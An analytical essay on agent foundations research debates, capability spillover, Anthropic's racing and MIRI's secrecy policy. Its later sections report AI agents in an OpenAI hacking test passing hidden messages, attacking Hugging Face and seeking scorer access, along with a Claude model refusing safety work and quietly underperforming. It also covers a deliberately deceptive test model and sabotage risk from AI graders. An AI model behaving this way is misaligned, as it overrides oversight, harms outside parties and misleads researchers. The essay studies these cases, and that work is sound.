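Altair thinks agent foundations differs from both science and mathematics, because its researchers want to understand something in the real world but use almost entirely mathematical methods. Scientists look for a theory that explains what they have observed and then test it on new observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair thinks agent foundations can rely on mathematics because agency is substrate-independent, meaning it doesn't depend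 on what an agent is made of. Addition, for example, is the same computation on an abacus and on a laptop, and nobody needs to examine either device to prove something about addition.

To Altair, being asked what experiments are planned feels like being asked why there is no soldered prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to learn from it would be too dangerous. Altair adds that existing AI models don't show the phenomenon in question, though they are useful for studying other questions, such as how those models are dangerous.

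The argument also depends on Altair's belief that decades of ordinary life and long discussions with other researchers have supplied enough information about agents, and that researchers still need to understand it. Chemists needed experiments because everyday experience is compatible with many theories of matter. But Altair thinks people already know the underlying laws of AI, such as the mathematics of computation and the algorithms by which systems learn. They want to work out what will happen, for example what fraction of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival.

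Altair's model for this is the theory of computation. Archimedes could not have discovered it, because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. But people in the nineteenth century, when Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers, could have worked it out if they had needed to, without knowing anything about transistors. More recently, researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

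Altair had written that Alan Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers replied that Turing's 1936 paper was about a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. Altair admitted to not being very confident about the original claim. If the readers are right, Turing's work is an example of pure mathematics that happened to become useful, rather than of someone setting out to understand a real phenomenon and succeeding by thought alone.

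### Consequences for work on organisms

If Altair is right, a correct theory of agents would apply to both cells and machines, so it would transfer easily between them. Biologists could use the theory, but their results would do little to support or refute it, just as counting objects doesn't make anyone surer that 7 + 5 = 12. Wentworth's reason for studying bacteria would mostly disappear.

Even so, some questions would remain empirical. A theorem about all agents doesn't settle whether a bacterium is one. Someone has to check whether the cell meets the theorem's definition of an agent, which means looking at its receptors and molecules.

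The definition of an agent is also unsettled. Altair writes that researchers aren't sure which substrate-independent thing they are studying and are still looking for the right mathematical objects. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others settled the definition of computation without experiments. They proposed definitions that looked quite different and proved that these covered exactly the same functions, which was good evidence that they had found something real. Agent foundations has no comparable agreement, so it needs outside evidence more than the theory of computation did.

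### The critics' case

An anonymous commenter who doesn't work in AI safety wrote the long first reply on LessWrong. The commenter argued that the vast majority of pure mathematics will never apply to anything, but people remember the few elegant pieces that later found a use and forget the rest. For every model that captures something real, a great many similar-looking models don't. Proof can't distinguish them, because the theorems in all of them may be valid. The commenter thought the only way to tell which models are right is to compare them regularly with observations.

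The critic also thought the comparison with computation assumed what it was meant to show. Computation turned out to have a simple and exact theory, but many other intuitive ideas have proved hard to formalize, and computation may be unusual. Even with computation, people needed experience to learn when the theory matters. For example, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, is of little practical use if the constants are enormous.

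In an older exchange that the critic quoted, one writer imagined two groups trying to find out how the planets move. One believes in a simple rule and starts with circles, while the other thinks nature is too messy for any rule. The circles are wrong, but the people who eventually find the answer are successors of the first group. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed about planets but not about questions such as what makes people happy or start-ups succeed, where he expected trial and error to get further than elegant equations. He has since changed his mind, writing in a comment under Altair's post that he now holds something very close to the view he used to criticise, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

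Mateusz Bagiński, who liked the post, thought agency might turn out to resemble complex systems more than computation. Researchers who study complex systems can prove some general results, but they also have to observe or simulate a great deal, and they often learn what to prove from a surprising observation. His example was Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law from the geometry of the networks that carry resources around the body. Probably no one would have looked for that derivation without the measurements. Bagiński leaves open which of the two fields a theory of agents will resemble, and thinks experience will settle it.

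The critic's most practical point was that tests are already available. Humans are generally intelligent and act as agents at least some of the time, and anyone can run cheap experiments on current AI models. If a theory of agency yields no claims about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about future AI. The critic quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no cleanly separated goal. If he is right, a theory that covers only agents with cleanly separated goals would not apply to the first dangerous ones.

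The critic also said that researchers lack data on how far the systems they want to align behave like agents. People are well described as agents in some respects and badly in others, and the critic wanted agent foundations to explain which are which. This point is harder for Altair to answer than the one about elegant mathematics, because even if agency has a simple theory, researchers may still need observations to find out where it applies.

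### Ideas first reached by thought

Another commenter, aysja, replied that many of science's basic concepts came from thinking rather than experiments. Aysja's examples included Turing machines, information theory, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Landauer's limit (the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information), and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure without exact repetition. Aysja answered the point about forgotten mathematics by saying that most experiments come to nothing too. In aysja's view, the value of the successes matters more than the success rate, and ideas that come from thinking account for a very large share of scientific progress.

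The critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists then studied experiments closely, which corrected the flaws in early versions and eliminated the theories that were wrong. Failed experiments don't count against the experimental method, since its purpose is to rule things out. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to find out that a theory is about the wrong thing.

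The examples support both sides to some extent. Schrödinger's is the most relevant to transfer, since he was a physicist who reasoned about living things from general principles and was broadly right. But he drew on measurements of how often X-rays cause mutations, and biologists accepted his idea because of later work on DNA. Turing machines are better evidence for Altair, because no experiment could have refuted Turing's theorems. The examples show that thought can produce the right concept before a decisive test exists, but not how often thought alone can identify the right concept among several plausible ones, which agent foundations would have to do.

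Altair's reply narrowed the disagreement. Altair had used "experiments" to mean things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality, and described constantly worrying about whether assumptions match the world. Once a theory made strong claims, Altair would look for concrete ways to apply it. After a little over three years of work, there was no such theory to check yet, and producing one might take a few more years.

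This position is more defensible than the one in the post, and it still requires the theory to be tested against evidence eventually. The remaining dispute is about when to test it. Altair's timing makes sense if the main difficulty is finding any precise theory at all. But if the main difficulty is that plausible definitions are easy to write and usually wrong, then even rough early tests of half-finished ideas would save years of work.

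### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory in physics. Critics of string theory complain that experiments can't reach its subject matter, because its distinctive effects appear at extremely small scales or in the very early universe. Showell thought agent foundations has the same problem because it reasons about idealised superintelligent systems and uses humans and existing AI mainly as cases to fit the theory to afterwards. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect to build computers and try them out.

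Altair replied that the aim was an account of "what the heck is up with agency at all", with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, rather than a theory of idealised superintelligence. Showell answered that, whatever the aim, the method was to study idealised systems, and asked to see the predictions. Altair denied that most of the field works this way, naming Garrabrant, Demski and Wentworth among others, but didn't offer a prediction.

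Cole Wyeth predicted that large language models would be fairly good at continuing sequences drawn from the universal distribution, which gives more weight to the output of shorter programs, as AIXI does. He expected them to do this from the examples in their prompt, without further training, and they apparently can. Wyeth also cited work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on similar artificial data made it better at predicting ordinary text. He called the connection very loose and was working on a better example.

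Wyeth's prediction comes closest in the exchange to a confirmed new prediction, the highest grade of transfer. However, it concerns how systems learn to predict, not how they choose or what goals they have. The universal distribution also comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, long before agent foundations existed. So the result counters the claim that such ideals have no bearing on real systems, but it gives little support to any particular theory of agency.

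One commenter defended string theory by saying that it accounts for everything physicists currently observe and also makes new predictions, but declined to say whether the same applied to agent foundations. Others disputed how well string theory does this. Even so, the comparison may be too favorable to agent foundations in one respect, because string theorists have to reproduce a large body of precise measurements, while agent foundations researchers have no agreed list of facts about agents that a theory must explain.

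### AI agents as test cases

Altair's claim that existing models don't show the relevant phenomenon was open to question in August 2025 and is much harder to defend now. The post's example of something to predict was the fraction of AI systems that will undergo instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured something close to this. They gave AI agents realistic, low-stakes computer tasks and recorded whether the agents broke instructions in ways that would be useful for many goals, such as by preserving themselves. They used eight versions of the set-up, varying factors such as whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear the instructions were and whether an honest route was blocked. After adjustment, the behaviour appeared in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

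This is a fraction of runs by current models, whereas Altair asked about a fraction of powerful systems. But researchers can vary the conditions and see what changes the rate. Altair found it hard to imagine this kind of experiment being relevant.

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in the directory names of a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about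 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents mostly wanted to learn how the exercise was scored. They had already worked out how to calculate the hidden text, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back because of it.

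The agents' interest in credentials and general-purpose access fits Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources. The incident partly supports Altair, because people reached this idea by thinking, years before any AI agent could illustrate it. But it also counts against Altair's claim that present systems don't show the phenomenon.

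Other behaviour was less predictable. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Others set traps that would send the group information about the scorer only after the agents that set them had finished. METR noticed no agents that only took advantage of others' work. Yet the agent that first proposed the traps removed its own shortly before submitting, after estimating that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. A theory of agency should explain when such systems act separately and when as parts of a larger agent.

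Decision theory offers one possible explanation. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, so they were somewhat like the psychological twins who cooperate under FDT and EDT. But the incident can't show that the agents reasoned this way. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for their behaviour. The investigators didn't study how the behaviour arose. In the reasoning METR quotes, agents mention altruism, fairness and obedience to the collective. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by mixing copies with unrelated models, or comparing models with and without the training.

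The evidence from the incident has serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long records to AI agents that they considered unreliable. They didn't have time to check the count of motives carefully, and they couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. The case is therefore more like an astronomical observation than an experiment. It also bears out part of Altair's worry about danger, since the agents being tested did real damage to an outside company in a test that OpenAI had meant to be contained.

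Altair could still reply that these agents are not powerful enough to show the phenomenon that matters. That may be true, but it is hard to argue while researchers are unsure which phenomenon they are looking for. Others also treat the field as a special case because powerful enough agents do not exist yet. But a later commenter on LessWrong pointed out that physicists study what will happen to the universe in two trillion years and still count as scientists. Physicists do this by testing their theories on what they can observe now.

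Such AI agents also weaken one reason for testing theories on organisms, which was that nothing closer to advanced AI was available. Researchers can copy an AI agent, rerun it under altered conditions and read much of its reasoning, none of which is possible with an animal. Organisms still have one advantage, because a bacterium that swims towards sugar can't be imitating human writing. Language models learn from such writing, including writing about how AI agents are likely to behave, so a model that seeks resources might be imitating it.

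## The case that capability research can help safety

Researchers can experiment on AI agents only because companies have built capable ones, and some people think that building still more capable AI will itself help safety. They argue that AI designed from theory would be easier to understand than the huge neural networks companies train today, and that safety researchers need the strongest models, both to study and to use as assistants. These two arguments are easy to confuse, but the second doesn't depend on agent foundations.

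### Progress through understanding

Cole Wyeth, whose research group is at the University of Waterloo, argues that progress in AI algorithms may be good for alignment on balance if it comes from better concepts. A large language model is currently one black box. Its developers know what training rewards, but very little about how the trained network reaches decisions. Wyeth thinks that if decision theory really explains something about intelligence, engineers should be able to use it to split the box into smaller ones with known functions. One part might predict observations, a second might use those predictions to plan, and a third might learn to predict the planner's conclusions to guide its later searches. Engineers could then try to split each part further.

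Separating the functions is harder than training one network to do everything, because a single network can combine them in whatever way works best. Developers who separate them usually lose performance unless they understand the functions well enough to make up the loss. Wyeth counts this as an advantage, because people could make progress this way only if they knew what they were doing. But such work would still make AI more capable, so its value to safety depends on differential progress, meaning how much it speeds up safety compared with dangerous capability.

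Wyeth sorts theories of intelligence by whether they describe the best action, policy or agent. AIXI and CDT are action theories, and EDT roughly counts as one. A policy theory, such as FDT, is about the best rule for choosing actions when others may read the rule and respond to it, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. An agent theory is about the best machine to build, so it must also account for limits on memory and computing time. In an extreme version by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is a string of bits on a computer's tape, and the problem is to find the string that would earn the most reward over its lifetime.

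Any AI will be a physical thing inside the world, so agent theory comes closest to the real situation. Wyeth still expects action theory to be the most useful in practice, and thinks people can build the first aligned general AI without solving every problem of embedded agency. Wyeth admits this may be partly wishful thinking, because the situation might be hopeless otherwise.

Reinforcement learning (training by reward) shows that a narrow theory can be more useful than a general one. Much of the field uses Markov decision processes, which assume that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. This assumption holds in many video games but not in most real situations, and the framework is far less general than AIXI. But it let researchers write efficient algorithms, some of which still work when the assumption is slightly wrong, as in robotics.

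### Wyeth's three tests

Wyeth has three tests of whether a theory of intelligence is likely to become useful. The first is whether its definitions are robust, so that arbitrary choices in the mathematics don't change the results. Turing machines do very well on this test, because changing the number of symbols on the tape, or letting the tape run in both directions, doesn't change which functions the machine can compute. A robust theory should also give roughly the right answer when its assumptions are only roughly true.

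Another test is whether an agent can learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified. For example, Bayesian probability theory doesn't specify what anyone should believe before seeing evidence, but people who start with different beliefs usually come to agree as they see more of the same evidence.

The remaining test is whether the theory has a continuous version. Engineers train nearly all modern AI by calculating how a tiny change to each number in the system would affect its score, then adjusting each number slightly to improve the score. They can't do this with a choice between two separate programs, because there is nothing halfway between them. A theory that involves such choices needs a continuous version before anyone can train a system on it.

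Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction inside AIXI, passes all three. It favours short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language, but the choice of language soon stops mattering. Suppose an awkward language makes the true program 100 bits longer and leaves a false rival unchanged. The true program then starts with 2^100 times less weight than it otherwise would. If the rival gives each new bit of data half the probability that the true program gives it, 100 bits of data cancel this handicap. Wyeth argues that transformers, the networks behind language models, work so well because training them to predict text is a continuous version of the same method.

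AIXI does less well because it both predicts and acts. If a badly chosen language gives great weight to worlds in which some harmless action is fatal, the agent may never try the action and so never discover the mistake. AIXI is guaranteed to learn to act well only in restricted classes of environment. Wyeth suspects that learning from a long record of past behaviour would help where exploration fails. Tree search guided by neural networks is a partial continuous version of AIXI, and Wyeth sees AIXI's influence in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go without being given the rules.

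Wyeth doubts that logical induction is a necessary step towards understanding real systems, because it relies on a market of separate traders and Wyeth finds it hard to see what a good continuous version would be. An AI might do better to handle logical symbols as one more task to plan and learn, without a built-in faculty for it.

Wyeth is fairly convinced that FDT is correct for the problems it covers, but thinks it covers few real problems. Wyeth expects the dependence between agents' choices, which is already hard to identify, to weaken quickly between large networks that aren't identical, and knows of no continuous version of the theory. FDT mainly outperforms CDT when agents are simple programs that someone can copy perfectly. Such cases may be less rare than they once seemed, because companies now run many copies of one model together, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 hacking test. But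 those copies were neither simple nor in identical situations, so it is unclear how well FDT applies to them.

Agent theories score worst. In Orseau and Ring's version, the best string of bits probably depends on the computer that runs it, just as a program written for one operating system may fail on another. General theories of this kind don't seem to have inspired any algorithms. Evolutionary algorithms come closest, and they have fallen well behind other methods.

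Agent foundations inherited the theories that do best on Wyeth's tests, while logical induction and FDT, which the field produced, both lack a continuous version. So the tests support using theory in AI research more than they support the theories that came out of MIRI. The tests may also be too strict, since a theory can help people understand a trained network without having been used to train it. For example, natural latents might help a researcher find a concept inside a language model even if nobody had used them to build the model. Wyeth acknowledges that the requirement for a continuous version is more controversial than the others.

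Wyeth proposes that agent foundations researchers should plan for their theories to reach working systems. In Wyeth's view, decision theory from five years ago should typically be the subject of a paper today at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, even if other people write it. Otherwise, an alignment method that relies on an advanced decision theory could hardly be ready in time, because someone has to test the decision theory first. Logical induction appeared in 2016 and FDT in 2017, so both are years overdue by this standard. Google researchers have at least brought embedded agency into the study of systems in which several agents learn together.

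### Can designed systems compete?

For the research to help safety as Wyeth argues, companies would have to use the more transparent systems in place of the opaque ones. Abram Demski expressed a similar hope in a 2025 post to *abramdemski's Shortform*. Demski wanted researchers to develop a safer kind of AI that the leading companies could switch to, which would make it easier for them to take signs of misalignment seriously. This might mean small changes to present models, a large-scale implementation of infra-Bayesianism, or something entirely new. The researchers would show that their system did better on several existing demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, without having designed it to pass those particular tests.

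In reply to Demski, Wyeth wrote that an infra-Bayesian system able to compete with language models would probably look like an ordinary language model with a modified training objective that encouraged caution in unfamiliar situations, and that few of the theorems would survive the change. Wyeth didn't expect explicitly Bayesian systems with workings people can read to match huge black boxes at tasks like predicting text any time soon. If Wyeth is right, infra-Bayesianism would contribute only an idea, the weakest grade of transfer, and the network would stay about as opaque as before.

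Demski thought this showed a lack of imagination. Developers now make language models into agents largely by rewarding whole chains of reasoning that lead to success. They could instead use similar networks in a design more like model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns how the world works and then plans with that knowledge. People could then examine the system's model of the world separately from its plans. Demski called the suggestion very speculative.

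Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the work on infra-Bayesianism, disagreed with both. She doesn't usually see safer language-model agents as a workable route to aligned AI, and wants a theory of agents first, comparable to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. Kosoy thought it more likely than not that there were more than 15 years left to develop one. She also refused to discuss rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public, because she thought the information could be dangerous. Wyeth replied that the conversation then couldn't go any further. The proposal about conference papers has the same problem, because a public test of whether a theory improves AI also shows everyone how to use it.

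Even a successful design might not have the effect Wyeth wants. A company that finds a useful planning method can add it to its existing network and gain capability without making the rest easier to understand. If engineers train all the parts together, the network may also do some of its planning in the part they built for prediction. Wyeth's own point about the value of letting one network mix its functions is a reason to expect this. The argument is strongest for an idea that improves AI only when the parts stay separate, but nobody in the exchange had an example.

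### Access to the strongest models

AI developers make a different case, which requires no theory of agents. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has argued since its early years that it can't lead on safety through theory alone and has to build advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment that illustrates this argument. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, was building a version of Claude with an ordinary public goal and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, thought that crude deception might disappear because it is inefficient. They could not settle the question by argument, and a model too weak to deceive anyone would not have been much use for testing it.

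Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that a safety practice has to be cheap enough for a competitive business before other developers will copy it or lawmakers will require it. Anthropic says that finding out how to make a practice cheap takes repeated trials on real products, and that without a leading model it "would simply be theorizing". Its examples include tools that test models for bad behaviour and filters that block attempts to misuse its models. The company also says that governments and the public take its warnings more seriously because it builds some of the most capable systems.

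These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to strong models, but they aren't all reasons for a safety-minded company to build them. In the same report, Anthropic estimates that outside effort equivalent to dozens of full-time researchers goes into looking for serious misalignment in its released models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with safety research for dubious reasons, a problem Anthropic had not found itself. So outsiders can do some of this work if a developer gives them access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. If that works well, the need to study strong models will be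 a weaker reason to build one. The argument about making safety practices cheap is less affected, because it depends on running the business.

### AI that does safety research

The developers also hope that capable AI will do much of the alignment research. AI already does some of this work routinely. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and score many of the tests for misalignment in their successor, Claude Opus 4.6. A Claude model also checks a sample of the coding work that Claude does for the company's staff, which is more than people could check by hand. It flags about 10,000 items a week, and another Claude model then discards the common kinds of false alarm.

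By August the company was reporting a wider effect, saying that AI assistance made its internal AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The estimate doesn't separate safety research from the work that makes models more powerful, and the speedup would be good news for alignment only if safety research sped up at least as much as that work.

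Vladimir Nesov, another participant in Demski's thread, thought that future AIs that do research will need directions to work on, and that without human research agendas they will have to rely more on their own judgement. Nesov therefore saw a point in developing agent foundations theories that humans alone couldn't make practical for decades, since even an incomplete agenda could become a prompt for a capable AI. Demski replied that an almost-ready alternative technology is worth much more in a crisis than ideas for AI to elaborate. Nesov answered that AI help could quickly bring an idea closer to use, and that even a finished theory would need such help before it could replace the largest models. This argument gives agent foundations a use if AI can do alignment research, but it applies to many other agendas too.

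The main difficulty is knowing whether to believe a model's results about alignment when nobody knows whether the model itself is aligned. Anthropic's list of possible catastrophes includes an AI that alters the results of safety research, either by mistake or in pursuit of a dangerous goal. The company rated the overall risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not negligible. Its confidence in the models that graded Opus 4.6 came mainly from dozens of hours of human review, and partly from the good record of Opus 4.5 in ordinary use. This evidence seems reasonable for models whose work people can still check, but it would be much weaker support for a model whose alignment research was too advanced for human reviewers to follow.

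*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a case from the August report that shows how checking can fail even now. Researchers asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, so that they could study the danger. Claude was willing to improve known methods but not to invent new ones, and the researchers didn't realise this until they read its notebook three days later. Mowshowitz blamed the company's procedures more than the model, since the request was for something dangerous and Claude should have felt free to refuse openly. Anyone who had relied on the results alone might have concluded that new methods were hard to find.

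AI may also have less time to help than the developers expect. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised Anthropic's February report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. In that case, the period when models are good enough to help with alignment but not yet dangerous could be short.

### The charge of racing

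On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement accusing the company of recklessness. The main charge in the Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), is that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it ...". The statement also accuses Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories included people who want AI to advance faster as well as people who want it to slow down, so they can't all have objected to speed itself.

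Some of the supporting facts come from Anthropic itself. In February it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, it told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next, a "virtuous cycle" that could give it an advantage over competitors. These facts show that Anthropic is competing hard to build AI that improves AI, but not how much slower its rivals would be without it.

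The February report is more useful to the critics on that question than their own statement. In it, Anthropic admits that it may be helping other developers to catch up. Those developers can train their models on Claude's outputs (distillation) and work out promising methods from what Anthropic releases. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. The company adds that even if its own models are safe, it may be speeding up others that are not. There may also be a moral effect. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the commentator Liron Shapira argues that a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build advanced AI.

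Anthropic replies that faster progress is not obviously worse. It might preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. Powerful AI might also arrive while computer chips are scarcer, which would limit how suddenly it could improve. And developers might still be using today's training methods, which the company considers less likely than some others to produce dangerous goals. But the report also lists costs of going faster, including less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. That cost matters to the case for access because the developers build strong models to learn from them before they become a threat.

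Anthropic's best-known reply is that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would catch up. It made this argument in June 2026, as Olson recounts in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has similarly said that his company is pursuing self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. When each company cites its rivals, the argument can be sound for all of them and still leave them all going faster than they would like.

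The reply also assumes that the rivals would keep advancing at the same pace. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* argues that Chinese companies often rely on distilling American models, so a slowdown in the United States would probably slow them too. Anthropic's own worry about distillation somewhat supports this argument. The argument is weaker for a rival such as OpenAI, which has the money and staff to keep advancing by itself.

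In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down together in improving their models' capabilities, with outside evaluators to confirm that each company had taken enough time over safety. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The proposal is consistent with the view that a single company can't safely stop, and it would answer much of the charge of racing if the others joined and kept to it.

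Without such an agreement, the value of Anthropic's position depends on what its researchers can do with their lead. LBC reports that Hubinger, who now leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned. Building such a system first would give Anthropic some control over when to use it, but the company would still have to find a plan for aligning it, or trust an AI to find one.

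## The case that research must be aimed at alignment, and that spillover does harm

Someone who studies agents to make AI safer may end up doing capability research without noticing, unlike people at a company competing to build the most advanced AI, who know they are doing it. The safety researcher may also spend years on questions that have no bearing on AI risk. Some supporters of agent foundations worry about both outcomes, but Wyeth, another supporter, thinks better concepts may help alignment on balance even when they improve AI.

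### Keeping alignment in view

In the 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott discussed how to grow the field. They hoped to attract experienced academics in areas such as complexity science and information theory, perhaps by lending each a junior alignment researcher as an assistant. Ammann had seen people become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" with no way to connect them to AI risk. Some ways of studying agency matter more to alignment than others, so Ammann wanted alignment to strongly guide which ones researchers pursue.

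MacDermott agreed, and suggested giving newcomers the basic problems of alignment and letting them decide whether studying agency was a good way to attack those problems. Otherwise a busy academic might build a research programme on a mistake that any well-read beginner would catch, such as assuming that a trained system's goal is whatever its training rewarded. Gietelink Oldenziel was more concerned with motives, and said recruits had to care about alignment so that they wouldn't "run off doing capability work". Gietelink Oldenziel thought it almost as bad when people used "alignment" as a label for whatever they already wanted to study.

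One reader's comment gives this worry some basis. The reader, who had contributed to the field, compared it to non-Euclidean geometry because it explores a strange world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. The reader found that world interesting in itself and wasn't sure that studying it should be tied to AI risk at all.

Biologists have even more reason to drift away from alignment, since they had their own questions about agency before AI came up. In 2023 Wentworth gave a talk at an artificial life conference, hoping to "nerd-snipe" (catch with an irresistible puzzle) people who study agency in living things. A puzzle is a good way to recruit them, but it gives them no reason to come back to alignment once they have solved it.

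Aysja disagreed in the comments, arguing that the field needs more people who simply puzzle about agency. Nobody yet knows what the basic concepts are, so a researcher who works backwards from a particular alignment problem may build on the wrong ones. Researchers who all start from the same few problems will also tend to think alike and miss what is surprising about real agents. Aysja pointed out that Claude Shannon, Charles Darwin and Michael Faraday did open-ended work that later theories built on.

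These are good examples of how people find concepts, though Shannon worked for a telephone company and so had a practical problem close at hand. None of the three had a deadline. Alignment researchers have time to explore as Darwin did if dangerous AI is fifty years away, but if it is five years away, most open-ended work will finish too late to matter.

Altair compared agent foundations to climate science. Most climate scientists want to reduce the harm from climate change, and they may choose their research topics for that reason. But day to day they study how the climate works, and it would be odd for a journal to reject a paper because it didn't help cut emissions. Altair thinks agent foundations researchers should likewise spend their days studying how goals work and how stable they are, while checking from time to time that the answers might still be useful.

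The comparison with climate research is persuasive about daily work but weaker on the choice of what to study and publish. Understanding the climate doesn't warm the planet, whereas understanding how goals work could help someone build a more capable agent. Aysja and Altair both defend curiosity against the charge that it wastes time, but the charge that it does damage needs a separate answer.

### Differential progress

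To see how differential progress works, suppose alignment needs 15 more years of work and dangerous AI is 10 years away. The world is then 5 years short. Two results, both of which help alignment, change this in opposite directions:

| | Alignment ready in | Dangerous AI in | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new result | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Saves alignment 3 years and AI 1 | 12 years | 9 years | 3 years |
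| Saves alignment 1 year and AI 3 | 14 years | 7 years | 7 years |

The result in the last row would advance alignment by a year and still leave everyone worse off. A discovery about bacteria that saves no time on either side would leave the shortfall at 5, however good the biology is.

The two columns aren't fully independent. If the result in the last row gave safety researchers strong models sooner, and this saved alignment another 2 years, the shortfall would go back to 5 years. This is the developers' argument for building capable AI, and it succeeds only if early access saves enough time.

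Some AI researchers describe spillover as a capability externality, using the economic term for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and that making systems safer in some respect is not enough. They also designed a form for researchers to analyse how their own papers affect existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential.

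### MIRI's policy of withholding results

MIRI responded to the same concern by announcing, in Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018), that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares explained the risk by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works out a lower and an upper bound for each answer instead of a single rounded number. The bounds show how large the error could be, but they don't make any calculation faster, so whoever invented the method could publish it without speeding up AI. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, and a programmer can write a system that does so without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central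 to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turned out to resemble interval arithmetic, but that publication might do harm if it resembled probability theory. He also thought it very hard to predict which ideas a given insight would lead to.

Secrecy was also meant to help researchers think. Researchers at MIRI, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences for AI capability they hadn't worked out, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares expected secrecy to have drawbacks, including harder recruiting, less outside criticism of MIRI's work, and less to show donors.

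In the main project it withheld, MIRI tried to find new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than systems trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI still kept most of its other research private by default, but it published some, including infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, a way of describing how a situation can be divided into an agent and its environment. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top priority.

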